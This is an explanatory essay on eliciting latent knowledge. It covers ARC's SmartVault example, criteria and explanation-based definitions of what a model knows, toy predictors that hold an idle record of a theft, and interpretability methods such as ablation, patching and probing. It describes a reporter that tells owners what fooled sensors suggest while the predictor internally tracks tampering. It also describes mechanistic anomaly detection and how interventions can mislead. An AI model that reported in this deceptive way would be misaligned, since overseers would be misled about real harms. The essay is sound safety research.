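# Does an AI model know a fact that its predictions do not use? Idle information and explanation-based definitions of knowledge

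## What does it mean to define a model's knowledge by explaining its predictions?

In AI safety research, an explanation-based definition of knowledge is a rule for deciding what a trained AI model knows. Someone picks a pattern in the model's outputs and explains, from the model's internal workings, why the model produces it. Under this definition, the model knows whatever facts the explanation has to use. The rule grew out of work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report things it knows that its ordinary outputs do not show. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend.

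### The SmartVault

The running example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that holds a diamond. Its sensors and actuators are too intricate for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system uses a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. The system runs the predictor on many candidate sequences. People, or a second model that imitates their ratings, judge the predicted footage, and the vault carries out a sequence whose footage looks good.

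Footage can look good because the actions stop the robber, but also because a fake has replaced the diamond or someone has tampered with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. An owner who sees only the footage cannot tell these cases apart. More cameras help until a plan is clever enough to fool every sensor, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that would work even then.

The predictor seems to have information that the owner lacks. It correctly forecast what the camera would show after the camera had stopped showing the room, and Christiano and colleagues argue that it could not have done so without "knowing" about the tampering. Their argument infers knowledge from successful prediction, so it applies only to facts that affect the footage.

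To get at this knowledge, one might train a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Training requires correct answers, which people can supply only for simple situations where they can see what happened. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on such data. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator locates the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so the loss (the error score that training reduces) does not distinguish them. They disagree when a trick is good enough to fool a person,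 and those are the cases where the owner needs the reporter.

Researchers still use this framing. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the same pair of reporters before introducing a new training method for language models.

### Seven signs that a model knew better

By ARC's definition, a method solves ELK if the resulting model, when asked a question, never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer. Without an account of what "knows" means here, nobody can tell whether a wrong answer shows that the method failed or only that the model lacked the knowledge. For example, if the predictor does not know that the diamond was stolen and its reporter says the diamond is safe, that is an ordinary mistake and does not show that the method failed.

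Measurements of a model's knowledge also depend on how "knowledge" is defined. *MechELK* (2026) describes a system that runs causal tests on a language model's internal representations to separate genuine latent knowledge from spurious correlation. It reports a 78.3% success rate at identifying latent knowledge where the model's visible answer was wrong or evasive. The meaning of that figure depends on what counts as genuine latent knowledge.

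Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition and said so. They worked by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" looks for a case where the proposal yields a dishonest one. For that they needed only clear cases, and they listed seven features that together make a strong case that a model knew better. Suppose a model M, on input x, answers question Q with A, although A′ is the better answer, and let Z be the thing in the world that Q is about. The features are:

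1. Q is unambiguously about Z, both on x and on the relevant training examples.
2. A and A′ are very different answers. If they are estimates of a quantity, they differ by much more than the uncertainty about it.
3. Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
4. M understands how people talk about Z, well enough to predict what they would say. It would also answer Q correctly wherever people could judge Z correctly, provided that this lowered its loss.
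5. Z is relevant to the loss. The best output depends on Z, and different outputs would have scored very differently had Z been different.
6. Some feature of M's computation correlates robustly with Z, and that correlation is causally responsible for M's achieving a lower loss.
7. On x in particular, M's outputs get a much lower loss in the real world, where A′ is right, than in a counterfactual world where A is the better answer. They do so because of that same feature.

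Items 1 to 4 mostly prevent quibbles about wording. The main requirements are loss relevance (item 5) and causal responsibility (items 6 and 7).

Suppose a robber removes the diamond and makes the camera show an old recording of it. If the robber had left the camera alone, it would have shown an empty pedestal, and a prediction of a diamond would have had a high loss. The loss therefore depends on the tampering. Suppose also that some internal feature of the predictor is active when there is tampering, and that the predictor puts a diamond in the footage because that feature is active. Then the feature is responsible for the lower loss, and this seems to be enough to say that the predictor knows about the tampering.

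Some facts make no difference to the footage, such as which of two accomplices drove the diamond out of the city. An internal feature might track this fact perfectly, but it would fail on both loss relevance and causal responsibility because no frame depends on who drove.

It does not follow that the predictor doesn't know who drove. Christiano, Cotra and Xu say outright that their criteria are not necessary for knowledge. They hardly treat them as sufficient either, since they can imagine a case that has all seven features although M, intuitively, did not know. A fact that meets the criteria can be confidently counted as known, but one that fails them is undecided. They accept this, leaving the final say to human judgment and pointing out that every training strategy they had examined failed on cases nobody would dispute. They thought that if researchers ever had to argue over what a model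 "really knows", that would itself be a sign of progress. This policy is sensible for people hunting counterexamples, but it does not help decide the case of the accomplice.

### From a regularity to its reason

An appendix to the 2021 report sketches a more definite approach. If a diamond is in the room at ten minutes, people expect it will probably still be there at eleven. Both reporters will give answers that fit this expectation. The direct translator's answers fit because the predictor has some internal structure that keeps diamonds where they are, and the translator exposes it. The human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a consistent story behind the footage. Someone who could trace the reason for the fit could therefore tell the reporters apart. The report acknowledges that this idea is vague about what a "reason" is.

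Christiano turned it into a proposal the following year, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The proposal starts with a set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does stay there. In these situations, the predictor's outputs follow a specific pattern. Millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, several cameras show it from mutually consistent angles, and its position and appearance stay the same from frame to frame. An arbitrary computation would not produce this pattern, so the pattern needs an explanation.

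One explanation is that training fitted the predictor to reality, and in reality diamonds stay put. Christiano calls this the teleological explanation and sets it aside. Once training is over, the model's weights (the numbers that fix what it computes) determine its output on any input, so it should be possible to explain the pattern without referring to the model's history. A mechanistic explanation does this in terms of the weights and the properties of the inputs, and it will differ from one predictor to another. A simple predictor might treat objects, including the diamond, as basic items with stable properties, and then the explanation is short. Another might simulate physics in detail, in which case the steady image is a distant consequence of photons reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

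The explanation, π, may not apply to a new input even if the predicted footage again shows the diamond in place. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, leaving the picture unchanged. According to π, the picture persists because the diamond's atoms stayed in roughly the same arrangement. Here it persists because the robber noted what the diamond looked like and made an object that reflects light the same way. Even if the replica were exact down to the atom, π would not apply. A diamond's atoms normally keep their arrangement because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, whereas here someone engineered an enormous disturbance to leave the same arrangement behind.

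The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also states the test abstractly. Let f(x) be a number that measures some property of the model's output on x, such as whether the diamond will appear safe, and let D be the set of ordinary inputs, over which f has the mean E[f]. For a new input x\*, the test measures how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the same reasons that explain the variation of f over D. ARC intended it as a safety method for flagging outputs that arise in an abnormal way. The test is connected to knowledge through the intermediate steps in these explanations.

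The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* illustrates that link with a deliberately crude example. A model often predicts that a smiling human face will appear on camera. Suppose one of its neurons represents a person being in front of the camera. When the neuron is on, the model predicts faces, and the neuron tends to be on in the right conditions. Finding that neuron is the hard part of explaining why the model predicts faces. The explanation will also be specific enough to distinguish a person in front of the camera from a picture fed into it. ARC doesn't expect real models to be this simple. The representation might be a direction in the space of activations (the values the network computes on its way to an output), or some complicated function of them, but the explanation would still have to include it.

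A model can represent something that is not in its basic vocabulary. The game of life, for example, is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and those rules refer only to cells and their neighbours. Suppose that a sensor at one point often reports a live cell exactly 200 steps after a sensor at a distant point does. The reason for the correlation is a glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses gliders to illustrate the general approach of locating structure inside a model by looking for the reason behind correlations in its output.

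### What counts as an explanation

For a large network, nobody expects a proof that the weights produce stable diamonds. ARC's substitute is the heuristic argument, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) introduce in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* with an example about prime numbers. Roughly one in ln N of the integers up to N is prime. To estimate how often x and x + 2 are both prime, one can start by presuming that the two events are independent. Multiplying their probabilities gives 1/ln²N, or about N/ln²N such pairs. Further arguments can revise this estimate. For example, if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. Other arguments can show that an estimate is badly wrong. The same presumption gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, but one of any two consecutive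 integers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. A heuristic estimator would be a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and systematically returns a best guess based on them, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it has a proof. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) compares the set of arguments to an observer's state of knowledge. Before any argument, the best guess for the sum of twenty unknown decimal digits is 20 × 4.5 = 90, and a proof that one of them is 5 moves the guess to 90.5. For a neural network, the quantity is some statistic of the model's outputs, and ARC hopes to find arguments about the weights that bring the guess into line with what the model does.

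This notion of explanation is still unfinished. In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator that met all their coherence conditions, and Christiano thought that causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety group Redwood Research, might provide a different notion of explanation that would work equally well. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, for the model or for any part of it. Nobody has yet stated the test for whether outputs come about "for the right reasons" as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and most work on it has paused.

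In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes an explanation as successful if an analyst can predict a computation's result by working through its statistical properties, and the prediction approximately matches what happens when the computation runs. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has such an explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding one for a trained network is feasible. For a definition of knowledge, whether explanations exist matters more than how likely we are to find them, since a model could know something in this sense even if nobody ever worked out the explanation. But the definition remains imprecise because the term "explanation" is not yet very precise.

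### The definition and its hidden parameter

A commenter on the 2022 proposal summarized it as a definition: the predictor knows P if there is a mechanistic explanation of its outputs that starts from P in the predictor's model of the world. The commenter was objecting that ARC had made its approach true by definition and so impossible to falsify. As a definition, though, it is attractive because it replaces an unclear question about what is going on inside a model with a question about what explains the model's outputs, which should have an answer once someone has specified what counts as an explanation.

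The condition "there is an explanation that starts from P" is too easy to satisfy, because a good explanation is still good after someone adds an idle premise to it. P should be necessary to the explanation, so that without the model's representation of P, the rest no longer accounts for the outputs.

The wording also passes over a choice. Which outputs, and on which inputs? Christiano's set-up does make the choice, in the function f and the set D, but it drops out of sight in the short version. Other work on the theory of explanation keeps it in view. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat explanations of networks as causal answers to "why" questions, and they define how faithful an explanation is only over some data distribution. On inputs from that distribution, the intermediate values in the explanation should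 closely match the model's own activations, layer by layer. This asks an explanation to account for more than Christiano's regularity does, since it covers the model's internal states as well as its outputs. With the choice written in, the definition reads:

> M knows P relative to target behaviour B if the explanation of why M produces B needs M's representation of P.

The target behaviour B is a set of outputs, over a stated set of inputs, that someone has asked the explanation to account for.

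The choice of B can change whether a model counts as knowing a fact, even when the model stays the same. Suppose B is the steady image of the diamond on nights when nobody breaks in. Explaining B requires the predictor's representation of the diamond, or of its atoms, but not any representation of camera tampering, so relative to B the predictor knows nothing about tampering. Now suppose B also includes some nights on which robbers play old recordings through the camera. The explanation then fails without the representation of tampering, so relative to this larger B the predictor does know about tampering.

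People do not usually talk about knowledge as relative to the behaviour being explained. A guard who watched the robber leave knows that the diamond is gone, whatever part of the guard's behaviour someone later tries to explain. A defender of the definition could answer that one choice of B is special, the obvious candidate being the model's low loss on its training inputs. That choice brings the definition very close to loss relevance and causal responsibility from the 2021 list. The difference is that failing the 2021 criteria leaves open whether the model knows a fact, while failing the explanation-based definition means that the model does not know it, at least relative to B.

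The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not always use "know" in line with this definition. It considers the possibility that nobody could train a classifier to recognise sensor tampering from a model's internals, even with perfect labels. In that case, it suggests, there is a deep sense in which the model does not "know" that it is tampering. Here ARC judges knowledge by whether a readout such as this classifier can recover the fact, rather than by whether the fact helps explain the model's predictions. It treats a readout as necessary for knowledge but does not settle whether one is sufficient.

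Suppose the predictor's activations contain a record that the diamond is gone, and a simple readout can recover it, but every frame of the predicted footage would be the same without it. If B is the footage, explaining B does not require the record, so by the definition the predictor does not know about the theft. That conclusion may be correct, or the footage may be the wrong thing to explain.

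## How can a model represent a theft that explains none of its predictions?

A toy predictor that tracks only two facts can show how a record of the theft goes unused. Information is *decodable* if some readout can recover it from the model's activations, whether or not the model uses it. *Idle information* is decodable but plays no part in explaining the target behaviour.

### A predictor small enough to check by hand

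Suppose a robber steals the diamond on one night in ten. On half of all nights, independently of any theft, the camera plays an old recording of the diamond on a loop instead of the live picture. Write T = 1 for a theft and L = 1 for a looped feed. The predictor's input settles both facts. From it the predictor computes a loop signal, equal to L, and a note N, equal to T. It then predicts a single image C by this rule:

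> C shows the diamond if L = 1 or N = 0, and an empty pedestal otherwise.

The rule correctly predicts what the camera shows every night. In the Alignment Research Center's similar description of the vault, the diamond appears safe if nobody tries to steal it, a defence stops the robber, or the robber tampers with the sensors.

| Night | Share of nights | Predicted image | Image if someone reverses the note |
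|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, live feed | 45% | Diamond | Empty pedestal |
| No theft, looped feed | 45% | Diamond | Diamond |
| Theft, live feed | 5% | Empty pedestal | Diamond |
| Theft, looped feed | 5% | Diamond | Diamond |

Before anyone looks inside the predictor, the uncertainty about the theft is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.469 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Reading the note removes all of this uncertainty. Seeing the predicted image removes only 0.186 bits, because a picture of a diamond still leaves a 5.3% chance of theft (0.05 divided by 0.95). Someone reading the note would therefore learn more about thefts than someone seeing only the images.

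If the target behaviour is the images over all nights, an explanation has to account for the empty pedestal that appears on 5% of nights. The loop signal alone can't explain it, because the signal is off on every live night, whether or not there is a theft. The explanation needs the note, so the predictor knows about thefts relative to this behaviour.

On a looped night, though, the image still shows a diamond if the note is reversed, because the loop masks the theft. The explanation-based definition gives no separate verdict for such a night, since it concerns what explains the behaviour over a whole set of inputs. The 2021 list by Christiano, Cotra and Xu is stricter. Its last item requires the internal feature to be lowering the loss on the particular input, and the note isn't doing that on a looped theft night. The definition and the list therefore differ on the 5% of nights that the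 owner worries about.

If the feed is now looped every night and the predictor's weights stay the same, C is always the diamond. Thefts still happen one night in ten and the note still records each of them, so it carries the same 0.469 bits. But the note is now idle. Reversing it changes no image on any night, and a complete explanation can leave it out because the loop signal is on and the rule gives a diamond whenever it is on.

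The predictor still uses the loop signal. Switching the signal off on a theft night makes the pedestal appear empty, so 10% of the images depend on it. By the explanation-based definition, the predictor therefore knows that someone has tampered with the camera but does not know that the diamond is gone, unless it must also predict the readings of a second sensor that a theft would disturb.

This verdict depends on how complete the explanation has to be. "There was no theft" accounts for the diamond on 90% of these nights without mentioning the loop. The Alignment Research Center's method for flagging abnormal outputs works with explanations that cover all but a small fraction ε of a behaviour. If ε were as large as 10% here, an explanation could include the note and omit the loop signal, or the reverse, so neither would be necessary. The verdict also relies on how the loop signal would behave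 on a live night, which is outside the target behaviour but is what makes it a signal for looping. The signal never varies on these inputs, so it carries zero bits, and measuring information can't settle what the images depend on.

### When a note only looks idle

An obvious test for idleness is to set the note to "no theft" and see whether any image changes. This works for the predictor above but fails for some similar predictors. Suppose a predictor keeps two notes, both equal to T. In one design, the pedestal appears empty on a live night if either note records a theft, so each note is a backup for the other. In another, the pedestal appears empty on a live night only if the notes differ, which they never do, so their effects cancel. A predictor could also have a single note with no connection to the image, or a note that affects the image only after a trigger that none of the inputs contains.

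| Design | Images that change if someone sets one note to "no theft" | Images that change if someone sets every note to "no theft" | Is the theft record idle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, feed looped half the time | 5% | 5% | No |
| Original rule, feed always looped | 0% | 0% | Yes, for these inputs |
| No path from note to image | 0% | 0% | Yes, for any inputs |
| Two notes, either one sufficient | 0% | 5% | No |
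| Two notes that cancel | 5% | 0% | Yes |
| Note that needs a trigger | 0% | 0% | Yes, until the inputs include the trigger |

In the last column, "the theft record" must mean all copies of the record taken together. Suppose the predictor has two notes about the theft, and either one is sufficient for its predictions. Neither note is necessary on its own, so if we judged them separately, the predictor would count as ignorant of the theft because it had recorded it twice.

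The cancelling notes are a harder case. Someone who explains the images by working forward from the weights has to mention both notes to show that they cancel. But they cancel because they are always equal, so the explanation would still hold if both notes recorded the weather instead of a theft. That seems a good enough reason to call them idle, though someone who counts every step of the computation as part of the explanation could disagree.

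Most of these designs have some counterpart in language models. Nearly all such models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their output to a running sum, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

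An MLP can hold information that has no path to the model's output. In GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers for a token and then compresses them to 768. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that at least 2,304 dimensions of the larger space therefore have no effect on anything later. They call a direction *causally disconnected* if setting it to any value leaves the model's outputs unchanged. In one MLP they studied, the disconnected part of a direction still separated two kinds of sentence, and did so more sharply than the connected part. They found no disconnected directions in the residual stream after layer 8, so information there at least has a path to the output.

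Cancellation seems to be widespread. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe an extreme case they call erasure, in which a later part of the model adds f = −x to x, so the output y = x + f is zero whatever x was. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for partial cancellation by comparing what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Over about 100,000 tokens, the average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one, and for some pairs it was as low as −0.4. The pattern appeared in five of the seven model families they examined, all but GPT-2 and Phi. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, which suggests that the next layer was responding to it directly. The next layer almost completely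 reversed many of the directions in which a layer wrote most strongly, and reinforced others.

A note could therefore disappear one layer after it appeared without being idle, because the next layer takes it as input before cancelling it and can use it then. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer may produce several readings of a token and the next may remove the wrong ones. For the "202" in "1,808,202", the readings might be hundreds, thousands and millions. A rejected reading would then have contributed to the prediction by being available for comparison. They did not test this idea directly, and the measurements fit other explanations too.

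The nearest term for the note that needs a trigger is *dormant*. Makelov and colleagues call a direction dormant if swapping in its values from other ordinary inputs barely changes the output, but some unusual value would change it a lot. A direction that never varies on ordinary inputs is dormant in this sense, but it isn't idle information because it carries no information about those inputs. Dormant directions matter here because an experimenter can activate one by accident.

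### Removing a part to see whether the model used it

Nobody can list every case for a real network, as the tables above do for the toy one, so researchers use interventions. They change an internal activation and see whether the output changes. *Ablation* disables a part by replacing its activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input. *Activation patching* copies in the activation from a chosen input to see whether the output changes to match that input. *Joint ablation* disables several parts at once, which would be necessary to detect the two sufficient notes.

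The effect of ablating the note depends on what replaces it. In the original toy predictor, with the feed looped half the time, setting the note to "no theft" changes 5% of the images and setting it to "theft" changes 45%. Replacing it with the note from another night, chosen at random, changes 9%.

A more serious problem is that an ablation can show almost no effect for a part that the model relies on. McGrath and colleagues documented this in 2023 using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which is small and old by today's standards. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one to be completed with the sport that Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct measure was how much the layer added to the logit of the model's top answer. The ablation measure was how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other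 prompts. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, although one would expect it to fall by at least that much, since an ablation might also disrupt later layers.

The reason was that later layers compensated for much of the loss, an effect called *self-repair*. When the team ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than it had before. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of the response tracked the size of the loss most closely at layer 23 of 32, where one explained 92% of the variance in the other. In the notation above, f is 0 while x has its normal value u, and becomes u when someone removes x, so the output is u either way.

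A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that information was idle. It is still some evidence, because the repair was usually incomplete and some effect remained. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups. Dropout therefore can't explain the self-repair in their model.

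Joint ablation can reveal some of the effects that single ablations miss. Much of the work on it tests GPT-2 Small on a grammar-like task called indirect object identification. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Three attention heads help to write the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three shifts the gap between the two names' logits by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight known backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

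Gong and colleagues turned this into a search method. They measure how much more the removal of each remaining head affects the model once the three main heads are gone than when the model is intact, and they rank the heads by that increase. The ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight backup heads, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When the team instead started by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the average score fell to 0.40.

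They also prove that studying the intact model, however carefully, cannot always close this gap. A perfectly silent backup and a head that does nothing can have the same activation, the same influence on the output, and the same effect when removed alone. They differ only once the main heads are gone. In the vault example, the backup would be a second note that the predictor uses only if the main one is missing. The explanation of the intact predictor's images doesn't need the second note, so that note is idle. The predictor still knows about the theft because it uses the main note.

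The method starts from the main heads, which may be unknown in a new model. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which make 487,344 sets of three, and larger models have far more. Although a single joint ablation can show that information was in use, showing that it was idle would require ruling out the combinations nobody has tried.

There is some dispute over whether real backups are silent. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that what looks like repair comes mostly from units that were already opposing the ablated component and now have nothing to oppose. The team tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the attribute asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the true-or-false verdict. The team moved these core neurons in steps from their normal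 value towards their value on the opposite statement, and measured what later units contributed at each step.

Contributions changed roughly in a straight line as the core's signal weakened, whereas a backup that switched on when the core failed would have stayed flat for a while and then risen. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 responded reliably, and lines fitted at three settings predicted the settings in between fairly well. In 52 of the 68, the contribution to the correct verdict grew as the signal weakened. One such neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 in the intact model, which counted against the correct verdict, to +3.9, which supported it. On this account, the common kinds of ablation move the core's signal different distances along the same line, without controlling how far. Similarly, the three replacements for the toy note gave 5%, 45% and 9%.

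This disagreement affects what counts as idle. A backup that is silent in the intact model explains nothing about that model's outputs, but a unit that already pushes against the answer helps explain how strongly the model favours it. Ahmad and colleagues have evidence from one true-or-false task, measured at a single token, and from the GPT-2 names task, where seven of the ten heads they could test fitted their account. That isn't enough to exclude silent backups elsewhere. But the intact-model methods that Gong and colleagues tried all scored somewhat above guessing (0.58 to 0.67), which suggests that even the well-known GPT-2 backups are not completely silent.

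### Patches that create a use

Activation patching can also mislead in the opposite direction, when the output follows the patch even though the model was not using what the patch changed. Makelov and colleagues show this in a network with three hidden units. The network takes a number x, sets its hidden units h₁, h₂ and h₃ to x, 0 and x, and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. Here h₁ holds a copy of x but has no effect on the output, h₂ could change the output but is always 0, and the output comes entirely from h₃.

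Suppose x is 1 and we patch in values from a run where x was 5. Patching h₃ changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction midway between h₁ and h₂ also changes the output to 5. The two runs differ along that direction only because h₁ differs, but the patch changes h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden units become 3, 2 and 1, so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. In the vault example, h₁ would be a record of the theft that the predictor never uses, and h₂ would be a unit that can change the prediction but never activates by itself. Patching both together would change the prediction from the diamond to an empty pedestal, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the predictor had been using its record of the theft.

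They then found the effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task with Mary and John. The right answer is the name that appears only once, and the model picks it out with the help of an internal signal for which of the two names came first. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the activations so that patching along it changes the answer as much as possible, on the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. Patching along the resulting direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Patching along the disconnected part alone had no effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. They also found a more powerful direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

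For comparison, the same search on the residual stream after layer 8 found a direction that cut the preference by 140.7% when patched. A cut above 100% means that the model now favours the wrong name on average. With the part that the main name heads could not pick up removed, the cut was still 127.5%, and patching the entire residual stream gave 123.6%. These results are what we would expect if the model uses the direction.

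In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the search method, rejected the word "illusion". They applied the test, which removes the disconnected part, to h₃ in the toy network. Changes in h₂ and h₃ can offset each other, so h₃ has a disconnected part too. Without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the full effect. h₃ therefore fails the test, even though it is the one unit that plainly carries the signal. They also noted that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, and concluded that the search had found nothing in that MLP. A small change in probability can produce a large percentage cut in preference. By their calculation, moving the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as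 a cut of about 50%.

The calculation about h₃ is correct, so removing the disconnected part can't be the only test. It doesn't affect the result for the whole MLP, which is more relevant to idle information because the replacement values are ones the MLP takes on ordinary sentences. The low rate of changed answers is less damaging than it looks, since models often spread a signal over several parts, and Makelov and colleagues had pointed out that three contributions of this size would be enough to change the answer. They also allow for a different description, in which the MLP has two paths for the order of the names, and these normally cancel. Under either description, the information in that MLP counts as idle by the definition.

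Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the problem more generally in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They tested three popular kinds of intervention, all of which produced activations unlike those the model produces by itself. The difference is harmless if it does not affect the later layers, but they call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs do not activate. In their worked example, a network puts an input in class A if its score is above 0. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to a member of class B raises its score from 0 to 0.5, entirely through a hidden unit that stays at 0 for every natural member of both classes. They also construct a patch that changes nothing in one context but changes the answer in another, so a finding of "no effect" applies only to the contexts tested.

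In a real network it is hard to tell which successful patches worked for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this by planting pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The planted pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which patches had depended on them. In one task, the model had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she". When Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes worked mainly through that pathway. The search optimises for a change in the output, which an unused pathway can produce as well as the real mechanism can.

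On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far a patched activation lies from ordinary ones did worse than guessing at catching such patches. Liu and Chen propose holding later neurons within the range they occupy on ordinary runs with the same answer, and measuring how much of the patch's effect remains. This separated right from wrong mechanisms well when the planted pathway pushed some neuron out of its usual range, scoring 0.82 to 1.00 on the same guessing-to-perfect scale. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the score on the three larger models was 0.39 to 0.70.

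In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in a test of subject–verb agreement that kept the search away from the direction the model normally uses. Liu and Chen treat those patches as candidates, not confirmed cases. The low figures do not show that Makelov and colleagues were wrong about the GPT-2 MLP, because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had already thought the danger was smaller, and because Liu and Chen's check can miss pathways that stay in range.

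An experimenter who suspected that the vault's predictor contained a theft note would do better to copy in a component's whole activation from a real theft night than to patch along a direction chosen by an optimiser. The test would also have to include nights when the feed is live, because when the feed is looped, the image would show a diamond whatever the experimenter did to the note.

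## Do trained networks carry information that their outputs do not use?

Most researchers study what information a network's activations contain by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations. To test whether the outputs depend on that property, they can intervene on the activations or design the training task so that the property doesn't help with it. Networks carry a good deal of information that their task does not need. Showing that their outputs do not use this information is harder, and some of the best-known experiments did not test this.

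### Information that the task did not require

In natural language inference, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, filtered a large collection of such pairs so that every main verb was in the past tense. Distinguishing past from present therefore doesn't help a network classify these pairs. After training a network on them, they gave it sentences in both tenses and trained a probe to identify the tense from the network's internal summary of each sentence.

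For a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the same network after training on an equal number of unfiltered pairs, it was right 82.9% of the time. The results were nearly as close for whether the subject was singular or plural (78.8% and 79.5%) and whether the object was singular or plural (75.5% and 76.1%).

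Most of the information about tense came from the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words, which had already been trained on other text. When the vectors started out random instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That was still above chance, and filtering the pairs again made hardly any difference.

Filtering is an imperfect test of use because tense never varies in the filtered pairs, and the network's answers might still change with tense on sentences where it does vary. A second experiment by Ravichander and colleagues avoids this problem. They used pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and counted the second string as following from the first if both began with the same letter. Then they inserted a c at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. A network that always answers correctly must give the same answer with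 or without the c, yet a probe could detect the c with accuracy well above chance. Networks with 10 hidden units did the task about as well as networks with 600, but the probe could read less about the c from them, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks keep irrelevant information.

Some of this information is present before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks to sort pictures by shape, texture or colour, which varied independently. One was AlexNet, an early image-recognition design. While its weights were random, a linear probe could read the colour perfectly from its last convolutional layer. In other pictures, many small copies of one letter formed the shape of a larger letter, and the probe could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, where chance was 4.3%. Training made the feature each network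 was trained to sort by easier to read and the others harder, but probes could still read the others at above-chance accuracy.

A network can carry a fact simply because the fact was visible in the input and training never fully removed it. If the vault's footage showed a robber taking the diamond, the predictor's early layers would probably contain some trace of the theft, whether or not any later layer used it. An untrained predictor might contain the trace too, so there is little reason to count it as something the predictor has learned.

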